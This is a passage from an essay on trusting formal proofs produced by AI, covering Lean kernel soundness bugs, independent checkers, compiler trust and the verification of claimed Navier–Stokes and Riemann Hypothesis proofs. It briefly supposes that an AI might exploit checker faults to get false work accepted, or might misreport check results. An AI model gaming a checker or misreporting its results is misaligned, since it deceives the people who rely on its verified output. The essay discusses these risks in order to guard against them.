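These worries grew when AI systems began to write very long Lean proofs. In September 2025, one called Gauss proved a strong form of the prime number theorem. Afterwards, in a discussion among Lean users titled *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) listed the usual tests: whether Lean accepts the proof, whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and whether a separate checking program accepts it. He noted that these tests leave subtler questions open, such as "Is the statement correct, and how does one know?" An AI system might have written a faulty definition that changes what the theorem means.

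Rute later urged the Lean community to think about how to specify target theorems, so that people can check whether a proof establishes the intended theorem. With a tool called Comparator, someone writes the statement without its proof in one file, and the tool checks whether a proof in another file establishes exactly that statement. Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) discussed the limits of such tools, which sometimes reject a correct proof over a trivial difference in how it states the theorem. Identical text in two files can also produce different statements. And if the target statement is wrong, Comparator will still accept a proof of it.

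### Whether OpenAI proved the right theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found a proof after about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

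The evidence that the Lean version is a derivation is strong. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that it has hundreds of thousands of lines and that members of the Lean community successfully ran it through checkers they had built themselves. De Moura has an interest in Lean's reputation, but OpenAI published the files, so other people can repeat the check. The check covers only the Lean version, not the 166-page paper that came with it. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that no refereed independent verification existed four days after the announcement.

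The dispute has mostly been about the statement. The official description, which the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) has on its website, asks for a proof of any one of four statements, "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Roughly, they are:

- **A.** In unlimited space, with no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth for ever.
- **B.** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
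- **C.** In unlimited space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists.
- **D.** The periodic version of C also holds.

OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Its *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and blows up. Proving C also requires ruling out every other smooth solution with bounded energy under the same force. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which accompanies the Lean files, describes the formal theorem as ruling these out too and refers to instructions for checking it with Comparator.

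An observer still has to read the Lean definitions to see whether they match that description. C is the claim that no solution exists, so if a mistake had made the definition of "solution" impossible to satisfy, the formal statement would be trivial to prove and Lean would accept the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* makes the general point that people still have to check that the Lean statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove.

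The critics object that C isn't the question they cared about, not that Lean's statement fails to match it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts think of the problem without an outside force, and he calls C a loophole. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem isn't. OpenAI describes C and D as the versions that would give a disproof, but neither one disproves A. A and C could both be true if no flow ever blows up on its own but a carefully designed force can make one blow up.

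Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach through forced flows with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends including the force because every fluid we know of is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is much more contrived than gravity. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, studied flows that share two features with OpenAI's. These flows are exactly symmetric about an axis in a small central region, and their average around the axis obeys certain limits on how fast it grows.

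They proved that such a flow can't blow up if the force is analytic, which means roughly that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The flow is then analytic at each moment before the supposed blow-up, so the symmetry in the centre extends to the whole region. They then showed that a symmetric flow within those growth limits stays smooth. A force of zero is analytic, so a version of OpenAI's construction without a force can't blow up if it keeps both the central symmetry and the growth limits. The theorem doesn't cover constructions that lack either one, so it doesn't support Howlett's report that OpenAI's method can never solve the problem without a force. Constantin and colleagues took the properties of OpenAI's flow from its paper and don't claim to have verified the construction.

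Even a perfect proof checker couldn't settle this dispute. A careful reader can catch a mismatch between the formal statement and the written one by comparing them. But the written statement can also differ from what people wanted to know, and in this case the experts disagree about what that was.

### Answers that come with a check

Programs other than proof assistants can also provide certificates. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 143 and 91 is 13, and also gives the equation 2 × 143 − 3 × 91 = 13. The observer checks the arithmetic and confirms that 13 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 143 and 91 must also divide 2 × 143 − 3 × 91, which is 13, so no common divisor is larger. The observer doesn't need to know how the program found these numbers.

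A certifying algorithm gives evidence with each answer so that users can check it. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour such algorithms after a mistake in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program reported that a planar graph was not planar, and it gave users no evidence to check. A certifying version gives a layout without crossings if there is one, and otherwise identifies a part of the graph that makes such a layout impossible.

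In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that give only answers. Their "program checker" tests a program's answer to one question, and may run the program on other questions to do so. The checker should very probably accept the answer if the program is right about every question, and very probably report a bug if this answer is wrong. It must also do substantially less work than the best known method for solving the problem, so a second copy of the program can't be used as the checker.

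In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two tables of numbers without recalculating it. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables, X and Y, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and gives Z as the product. Recalculating the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The observer instead tosses coins to make a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies Y by the list and X by the result, and compares this with Z multiplied by the same list. This takes at most three million multiplications. If Z is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so its chance of passing every check with twenty lists made this way is less than one in a million.

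Pollack points out that a written record of such a check shouldn't convince anyone else, because the person who wrote it could have made up the coin tosses. So everyone who doubts Z has to toss their own coins. A formal proof, by contrast, is just as good when someone passes it on.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used certificates to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that it is for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a colouring, and a short program can check it against every triple. The certificate for 7,825 has to rule out all $2^{7825}$ colourings, which is more than $10^{2355}$.

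They expressed the problem in propositional logic, with letters that are true for red and false for blue, and gave it to a SAT solver. This is a program that looks for a row of the truth table in which all the statements on a list are true. If there is no such row, the solver can print a refutation, which adds statements to the list until it contains an obvious contradiction. For example, take this list:

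1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q

The refutation begins by adding "p". To check this step, suppose p is false. Then statement 1 requires q to be true and statement 2 requires it to be false, so p has to be true. But if p is true, statement 3 requires q to be true and statement 4 requires it to be false. No row makes the whole list true. Each check involves only looking for statements that leave one possibility open and following them up, with no guessing. (The format Heule and colleagues used also allows some steps that don't follow from the list, provided they can't turn a list that has a solution into one that has none.)

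The solver divided the problem into a million cases and finished in about two days on 800 processor cores. The refutation took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it with a separate program and published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate that others can use to rebuild the refutation.

This established that a propositional formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly expresses the problem about coloured numbers. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Peter Schneider-Kamp and colleagues later dealt with both of Pollack's questions. They checked the refutation again with a program they derived from a formal proof of its correctness. They also stated the original problem in the proof assistant Coq and proved there that if the formula has no solution, the colouring doesn't exist. Someone still has to read the Coq statement, but it is much closer to the original question than the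 formula is.

### What happens to premise (1)

Premise (1) of the central argument was that to verify M, an observer must judge that its conclusions follow. With certificates, the observer can verify M's conclusions without verifying M itself, which might contain billions of numbers that nobody understands. The observer reasons that the checker accepts only what follows and has accepted this conclusion, so the conclusion follows. For the system with K and S, judging the checker means understanding two axioms, one rule and a dozen lines of code, and the observer has to do it only once.

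The observer can judge the checker only by reasoning, so the rest of the central argument applies to that judgment. They rely on much less reasoning than before, but they still use modus ponens to judge a checker for modus ponens. A fault in the checker, or in the computer that runs it, would also undermine the result.

An observer can use certificates to build a reliable machine out of an unreliable one. The new machine passes M's proofs to the checker and prints "follows" only when the checker accepts one. If the checker is sound and works as designed, every "follows" it prints will be right, however unreliable M is. No amount of testing M could establish that. But M may fail to find a proof when there is one, so the new machine might not compute the function "follows from". An observer also can't tell from the proofs whether M found them by inference or by some other method.

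### What certificates cost

Writing formal proofs used to take so much work that few people tried it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. He guesses that a page of a research paper takes twenty times as long, which comes to 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166 pages. OpenAI reported 17 hours. Even if his guess is off by a factor of ten, AI has made formal proofs far faster to write.

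The size of a proof depends partly on how its author approaches the problem. Pollack's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could write out its value at 100. Someone who tries to prove that this value minus itself is zero by calculating the value will never finish, but it is easy to prove that any number minus itself is zero and then apply this to the value.

A certificate can also establish a result without helping anyone understand it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed OpenAI's proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper needed serious rewriting before it could teach them much. Lei and Ren (2026) wrote *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and its sequel, Part II,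 to give a readable account, and claimed no original mathematical contribution. An observer who only wants to know whether C is true doesn't need such an account, but mathematicians usually also want to know why it's true.

### Where there is nothing to check

As far as anyone knows, some answers have no certificate of manageable size. M can always support "does not follow" with one row of a truth table, but no formal system is known to have reasonably short proofs for all valid arguments in propositional logic, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For some problems with a few hundred letters, "follows" might therefore be correct even though every proof M could print would be too long to store.

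A program may also reach a result without keeping a record of its work. In 1989 Clement Lam and colleagues announced, after thousands of hours of computing, that a kind of geometrical arrangement called a projective plane of order ten does not exist. Their programs had searched for one and found nothing. Pollack says such an argument is hard to believe because readers cannot apply their own intuition to it. In 2021 Curtis Bright and colleagues repeated the search with SAT solvers that produced certificates. They confirmed the result but found inconsistencies in Lam's search and in a later one meant to verify it.

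Some reasoning can't produce a proof even in principle. If a machine examines a scan and reports that the patient probably has a tumour, its conclusion could be false even if everything it noticed in the scan is true. An observer can check how often the machine has been right about similar scans, but that is testing again, with all its limits. When a language model argues in ordinary English that a contract permits something, an observer could try to translate the argument into a formal system, but they would have to decide what terms like "reasonable notice" mean, which may be what the parties disagree about.

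A formal statement about the physical world covers only what its author put into it. An engineer can prove that a bridge in a mathematical model will carry a certain load, but the proof doesn't show that the steel in the real bridge is as strong as the steel in the model.

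## How the proof checker itself is checked

A proof checker is also a machine that its makers describe as logical, so an observer who relies on one has to ask the same question about it as about M. A single fault in a checker can undermine every proof it has checked.

### The layers under a verdict

Suppose a checker prints "accepted" for a proof. The observer can rely on this only if all of the following work:

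1. The logic: its axioms must be true, and its rules must never lead from truths to a falsehood.
2. The kernel's code: it must apply those rules and no others.
3. The compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for the processor: the instructions must do what the code describes. This also goes for any ready-made code that the compiler adds.
4. The operating system: it must load the right program and the right proof, and keep other programs from altering either.
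5. The hardware: it must carry out the instructions correctly.

These layers make up the checker's trusted base, and even the first can fail. Bertrand Russell found in 1902 that the axioms of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* lead to a contradiction, so a perfect checker for Frege's system would accept a proof of anything. The last layer, the hardware, can fail too. Intel's 1993 Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a table inside the chip lacked several entries.

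The operating system is by far the largest program on the list, but probably not the most dangerous. An accidental fault there is much more likely to crash the checker than to turn "rejected" into "accepted", and people who use the system for other work would also notice it. A fault in the checker's kernel can go unnoticed for years because it affects only proofs that hardly anyone would write.

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, names three ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a proof assistant: testing it, writing an independent second implementation, and formally proving it correct.

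### Reading and testing the kernel

People can also read the kernel. Henrik Böving told Lean users in 2024 that Lean's kernel was a couple of thousand lines of C++, which is short enough for one person to read. But reading finds only mistakes the reader can recognise, and kernels do more than the dozen-line checker for K and S. In Lean and Coq, a statement is a "type" and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. This often requires calculating whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal.

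Mathlib supplies an enormous number of valid proofs for testing whether Lean's kernel accepts what it should. But the most serious mistake is accepting an invalid proof, and someone has to invent invalid proofs to test for that. Carneiro observes that soundness faults usually come from errors the developers never thought of and so never tested for. Nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4 to make it faster, and introduced some faults in the process.

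In 2026 people began to use AI systems to look for such faults, and found some in Rocq (formerly Coq) and in independent checkers for Lean. In March de Moura published a defence of Lean's record. On 22 July Lean's developers corrected a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the fault could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The fault did not affect people who checked proofs with Comparator.

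The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. Five of them fix soundness faults, including two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five faults could also mislead Comparator if the user didn't run an external checker. A patch on 21 August closed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*.

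One of Selsam's faults would have been very hard to find by reading. The kernel's equality test doesn't accept unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had found and chained them together, so if it had found that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, it would also accept that *a* equals *c*. That inference is valid, but the kernel might have rejected *a* equals *c* if it hadn't made the first two comparisons, so its result depended on what it had done before. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result each time, and a specially built input could exploit the difference to prove False. The developers replaced the chains with a plain list of past results.

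All three routes need deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who writes their own Lean proof is very unlikely to produce such input by accident, so these faults give little reason to doubt the existing library. They matter to anyone who checks a proof from an untrusted source, as an observer of M does.

When a user defines a new type, Lean's kernel generates rules for reasoning about it. Lean's developers also made the kernel check those rules before using them. This can stop a proof that exploits a fault nobody has found yet, as long as the fault leads to a bad rule.

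### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The main independent checker for Lean proofs is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* recommends using it to cross-check the official kernel's results. A false proof then has to get past two programs written by different people.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

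De Moura explained in a postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the two programs had unrelated faults. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. nanoda checked that part but didn't check a name inside another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check, and the old version of nanoda checked this expression but accepted it.

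Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that this fault, unlike Hulin's, could be exploited even through Comparator, and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The nanoda fault, which Jeremy Chen reported, was fixed about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the correction, suggested that the reports came close together because models capable of finding such faults had only recently become available.

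De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct faults in two programs. His conclusion is fair, and the current version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. But the checkers have to be correct when the observer uses them, and on 25 July anyone who hadn't updated nanoda for a week would have had two programs that accepted the false proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson, does not gloat about the case. People have also found soundness faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

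A third checker might not have helped. Lean4Lean is Carneiro's checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. But Carneiro based its treatment of type definitions on the official kernel's, so it had the same fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as not really an independent implementation.

Nanoda's independence from the official kernel does not always make it the better second check. One of the faults that Lean's developers corrected on 21 August was in both programs. When either program could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed that the expression was not one, when it should have rejected the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, both accepted the same false proof. The developers believe that Lean4Lean, which derives from the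 official kernel, does not have this fault, so it would probably have caught the mistake.

### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss one in 1,000 bad proofs and their failures are independent, both miss a given bad proof with probability $1/1000 \times 1/1000$, or one in a million. If the second checker is a copy of the first, they miss the same proofs, so running both is no better than running one.

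Two checkers can miss the same bad proof even if their programmers never spoke to each other. Suppose that 1% of bad proofs are tricky, and that each checker misses one in ten of those but catches all the others. Each checker then misses one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures on tricky proofs are independent, both miss a bad proof with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or once in 10,000 cases. That is a hundred times as often as the one in a million we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

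In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of these cases, far more than independence would predict, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

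These calculations also assume that bad proofs arrive at random, which isn't true when someone is looking for a proof that both checkers accept. With independent failures at the rates above, even a blind search through a million bad proofs has a 63% chance of finding one that gets past both. A directed search does much better, because the searcher can look for a fault in each checker separately and then try to combine them in a single proof, as in the Collatz case. The chance of success then depends on whether both programs contain usable faults and whether those faults can be combined, neither of which can be inferred from the one-in-a-million figure.

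More checkers make this harder, and there are now many. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena was comparing 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Some are variants of one another, but they include programs written in Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language. Twenty-seven checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some of them declined to judge a number of those proofs. The other nine each accepted at least one, and their failures again clustered, with six accepting the same invalid proof.

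The Collatz fault is among these tests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* records that the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean now reject the false proof, while an older version of the official kernel accepts it. Anyone can download the tests and correct their checker until it passes, so a perfect score is good evidence that a checker is free of the known faults but much weaker evidence that it has no others.

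Checkers can disagree about valid proofs too. Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the valid ones. One of the seven, named "navier-stokes-euler", appears to be the proof OpenAI released in September. Twenty-seven checkers accepted it, eight gave no verdict, and only Lean4Lean rejected it. The Arena counts the rejection as a mistake, which is very likely right, but the vote doesn't establish it. To settle a disagreement, someone has to find the step on which the checkers differ and work out which one applied the rules correctly.

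### Faults that are not in the source code

Neither reading a kernel nor comparing it with another one checks the third layer. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could add instructions that appear nowhere in a program's source code, the text that people write and read.

Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old version. Thompson imagined an altered compiler that adds a secret way in when it compiles the login program, and copies its own alterations into any new compiler it compiles. After building this compiler once, an attacker can remove every trace of the alterations from its source code, and each compiler will still pass them on to the next. An altered compiler could likewise make a proof checker accept certain false proofs, and someone who read all the source code of the checker and the compiler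 would find nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler worked out a countermeasure in the 2000s. The observer needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code will look different from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates differently, but it should behave as the source code describes.
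2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit by bit.

Suppose the suspect compiler came from compiling its own source code with itself. If it behaves as its source describes, then it and the result of step 2 were both produced from the same source by a compiler with that behavior. They should be identical, provided that this compiler always gives the same output for the same input. If the suspect compiler carries Thompson's alterations, the two will differ unless the second compiler makes matching alterations.

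The second compiler must not contain the same attack, but it doesn't otherwise have to be trustworthy. This is the independence assumption again, and it is easier to accept here because an attacker would have to alter both compilers in advance, and the observer can choose the second one from many, including very old ones. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source code to check whether it is correct.

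Ordinary mistakes in this layer are much more common than attacks. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a text. Its compiled code sometimes gave a different result from its logical definition. A proof could use both results to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was not in the kernel. Lean adds an axiom to any proof that trusts the compiler in this way, so an observer who lists the proof's axioms will see it.

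The kernel also depends on other code. One of the three faults Selsam reported was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages a program's memory. The runtime used a 32-bit counter to track how many times a program was using each object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built input could overflow the counter and make the official kernel accept a proof of False. Lean's developers also stopped supporting old versions of a widely used arithmetic library because they occasionally gave wrong results. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime or this library avoid the corresponding faults, which is a good reason to run one even if its author copied the official kernel's method line by line.

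### Proving that a checker is correct

The third remedy is a formal proof that the checker's rules are sound or that its code follows them. Gödel's theorem restricts proofs of soundness, but it doesn't prevent a system from proving that a particular program applies the system's rules correctly.

John Harrison worked mainly on the first kind in 2006. HOL Light, the proof assistant he created, has a kernel of only a few hundred lines. He described its logic inside HOL Light and proved, in ordinary HOL Light, that the logic is consistent if it leaves out the axiom that there is an infinite set. To prove that the full logic is consistent, he had to add an axiom that supplies a much larger universe of sets. His description of the rules followed the kernel's code closely, but it left out the rules for introducing definitions. It also didn't cover the compiler for OCaml, the language he wrote HOL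 Light in. That mattered because older versions of OCaml let a program change the letters in existing text, including the text of a theorem the kernel had already accepted.

Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, closes most of this gap. They proved that every theorem Candle outputs is true according to the standard meaning of HOL Light's logic, and the proof extends to the machine code that the processor runs. They used CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted separately. The result assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists and that the processor and operating system behave as formally described. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, mentions that Kumar released his Collatz "disproof" as part of the launch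 of a company that uses Candle, so he had an interest in drawing attention to Lean's fault, though the fault was real.

Coq's logic is richer than HOL Light's, which makes its checker harder to verify. In the MetaCoq project, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Coq's core in Coq itself. In 2020 they published a proof that it accepts an expression only if the expression has the type claimed for it, and they later proved that it accepts every such expression. They had to assume normalisation, the property that every calculation in the theory eventually stops. Coq can't prove this about its whole logic, because doing so would also prove the logic consistent. The checker also omits some features of Coq, such as its module system.

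Carneiro began a similar project for Lean 4, aiming to prove that the code of the proof checker Lean4Lean follows Lean's rules. He had earlier shown that Lean 3's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add axioms for any finite number of very large infinite sets. That proof doesn't cover some of Lean 4's additions to the kernel.

While he was doing this, he found a mistake in his earlier work. To prove that an expression has essentially only one type, he had assigned levels to facts about types. His argument required the combination of a fact at level 2 and a fact at level 3 to be at level 3, the higher of the two. In general the combination is only at level 5, their sum, so the argument fails. In the 2024 paper he lists the uniqueness claim as a conjecture. He can still prove consistency another way, but the proof that the checker is correct depends on some form of the conjecture.

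A closely related conjecture is that if the type of functions from A to B equals the type of functions from C to D, then A equals C and B equals D. A kernel relies on facts like this whenever it compares two types piece by piece. In *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?* (2025), Meven Lennon-Bertrand studied the conversion checker, the part of a kernel that decides by calculation whether two expressions are equal. He found that such facts are enough to prove most of what people want from a conversion checker, without assuming normalisation. This is encouraging for Lean, because normalisation fails for its logic. But he studied a simpler theory, so someone still has to prove the corresponding facts for Lean.

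Lean4Lean's proof also doesn't yet cover how users define new types. The LessWrong post describes these definitions as one of the last parts that need formalising, especially "nested" ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The official kernel's Collatz fault was in its handling of nested definitions, and the proof can't rule out similar faults until Carneiro and his collaborators finish this part.

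Carneiro also designed Metamath Zero, with a logic and proof format simple enough for a small program to check proofs very quickly. In 2020 this checker took less than a fifth of a second to check a large library of proofs in set theory. Carneiro aimed to prove, starting from a formal description of the processor, that the checker's machine code accepts only valid proofs. He then planned to use it to check proofs produced by other systems. In his 2020 paper, he described the correctness proof as still to be done.

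### Who checks the proof about the checker

These correctness proofs are far too long to check by hand, so Lean's own kernel checks the ones about Lean4Lean. If the kernel has a fault that lets it accept a proof of False, the same fault could let it accept a proof that a bad checker is correct. Like other mathematicians, Carneiro and his collaborators are unlikely to exploit such a fault by accident. The risk would be greater if they let an AI system write the missing parts and checked only that the kernel accepted them. They can reduce the risk by running the finished proof through nanoda and other checkers.

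HOL4, a different proof assistant, checked Candle's correctness proof. A bug in HOL4's code would therefore matter only if it made HOL4 accept an error in this particular proof. But HOL4 and HOL Light use nearly the same logic, so if that logic were unsound, checking the proof in HOL4 might not reveal it.

Rute wrote in 2025 that very cautious users would trust even a formally verified checker only as far as they trust everything it runs on. Proofs can also cover the layers beneath the checker. In the 1980s, researchers at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, began to connect proofs about a small operating system, a compiler, an assembler and a processor design, down to its logic gates. A manufacturer later built one of their processors. Their proof covers the design, but a particular chip can still have a manufacturing defect, or a stray particle can flip one of its bits.

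For hardware faults, running the check again is more useful than another proof. A stray particle will almost never have the same effect twice. A design mistake, like the Pentium's, affects every chip of that model, so the second run should use a processor from a different manufacturer.

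## What we know when no person can follow the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and he wrote a four-page note to accompany it instead of a paper. Someone who read one line a second without a break would need about 200 days to finish. Alpöge doesn't claim to have mastered it all, and said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026).

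Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians can extend this function in a natural way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If that is true, the number of primes up to any limit stays very close to a standard estimate.

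### The four criteria

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They used four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, had set out nine days earlier. The non-profit that develops Lean endorsed the certification.

The statement must be correct. Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project that produced it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, the statement is that for every complex number $s$, if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 because Lean assigns the zeta function a value there, as it does for division by zero, although both are undefined in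 ordinary mathematics.

This criterion relies on people. Experts in Lean and in number theory had read the definitions to answer the second of Pollack's two questions, which no program could answer for them. The definition had also been in Mathlib for more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

The library must also compile. Dozens of people reported that it compiled without errors and gave them all the same export file, a plain record of the proof that a kernel can check. A hardware fault or a corrupted copy is therefore very unlikely to explain the result, but code in the library could still misbehave in the same way on every computer. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a cr.yp.to page about a different Lean proof, warns that malicious code in a project can spoil its verification or even destroy files, because Lean is a general-purpose programming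 language.

The third criterion is that the library proves the statement the experts vetted. In 17 million lines, a reader could easily miss one that changes the meaning of a symbol. Members of the community therefore put the statement in a short, separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. A person still has to read the file but relies on the two programs for the comparison.

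Finally, the proof must be valid. The communities report that Lean's official kernel accepted the export, as did con-leche, another checker called con-ron, and several checkers that other people had written in various programming languages. The export is inert data, so no code hidden in Alpöge's files could run during these checks. Con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This matters because an AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work might stumble on a kernel fault, like those of July 2026. The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent and the computers working properly.

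Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right for the fourth criterion, but it leaves out the first. If the experts had misread a definition, the Riemann Hypothesis would still be open even if every checker worked perfectly.

### Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks

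The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he compiled all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines). Nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4Lean also accepted every file, although five passed only after he raised the limit on calculation steps. He also looked into whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of the first criterion, because a badly defined zeta function would probably not have the right relation to the primes.

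Some of this checking took longer than the certification. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for Lean's official kernel to finish rechecking the full export. The communities had listed that kernel among the successful checkers the day before, but he could not yet confirm its success from his log.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo started again from Alpöge's archive. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he had finished four checks without errors by 21 November. All the files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them all when he ran them through it again. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations they use. The theorems cover the original hypothesis and its generalised form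 for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of zeta.

Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Lean's kernel and nanoda produced the results, and Claude Code only operated them. This matters because Claude helped to find the proof, and an observer may not want it to help check the proof too. If Claude Code had misreported a result, anyone could discover this by running Rubinstein's published scripts, and Sutherland's separate runs agree with Rubinstein's.

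### Looking for a proof that people can read

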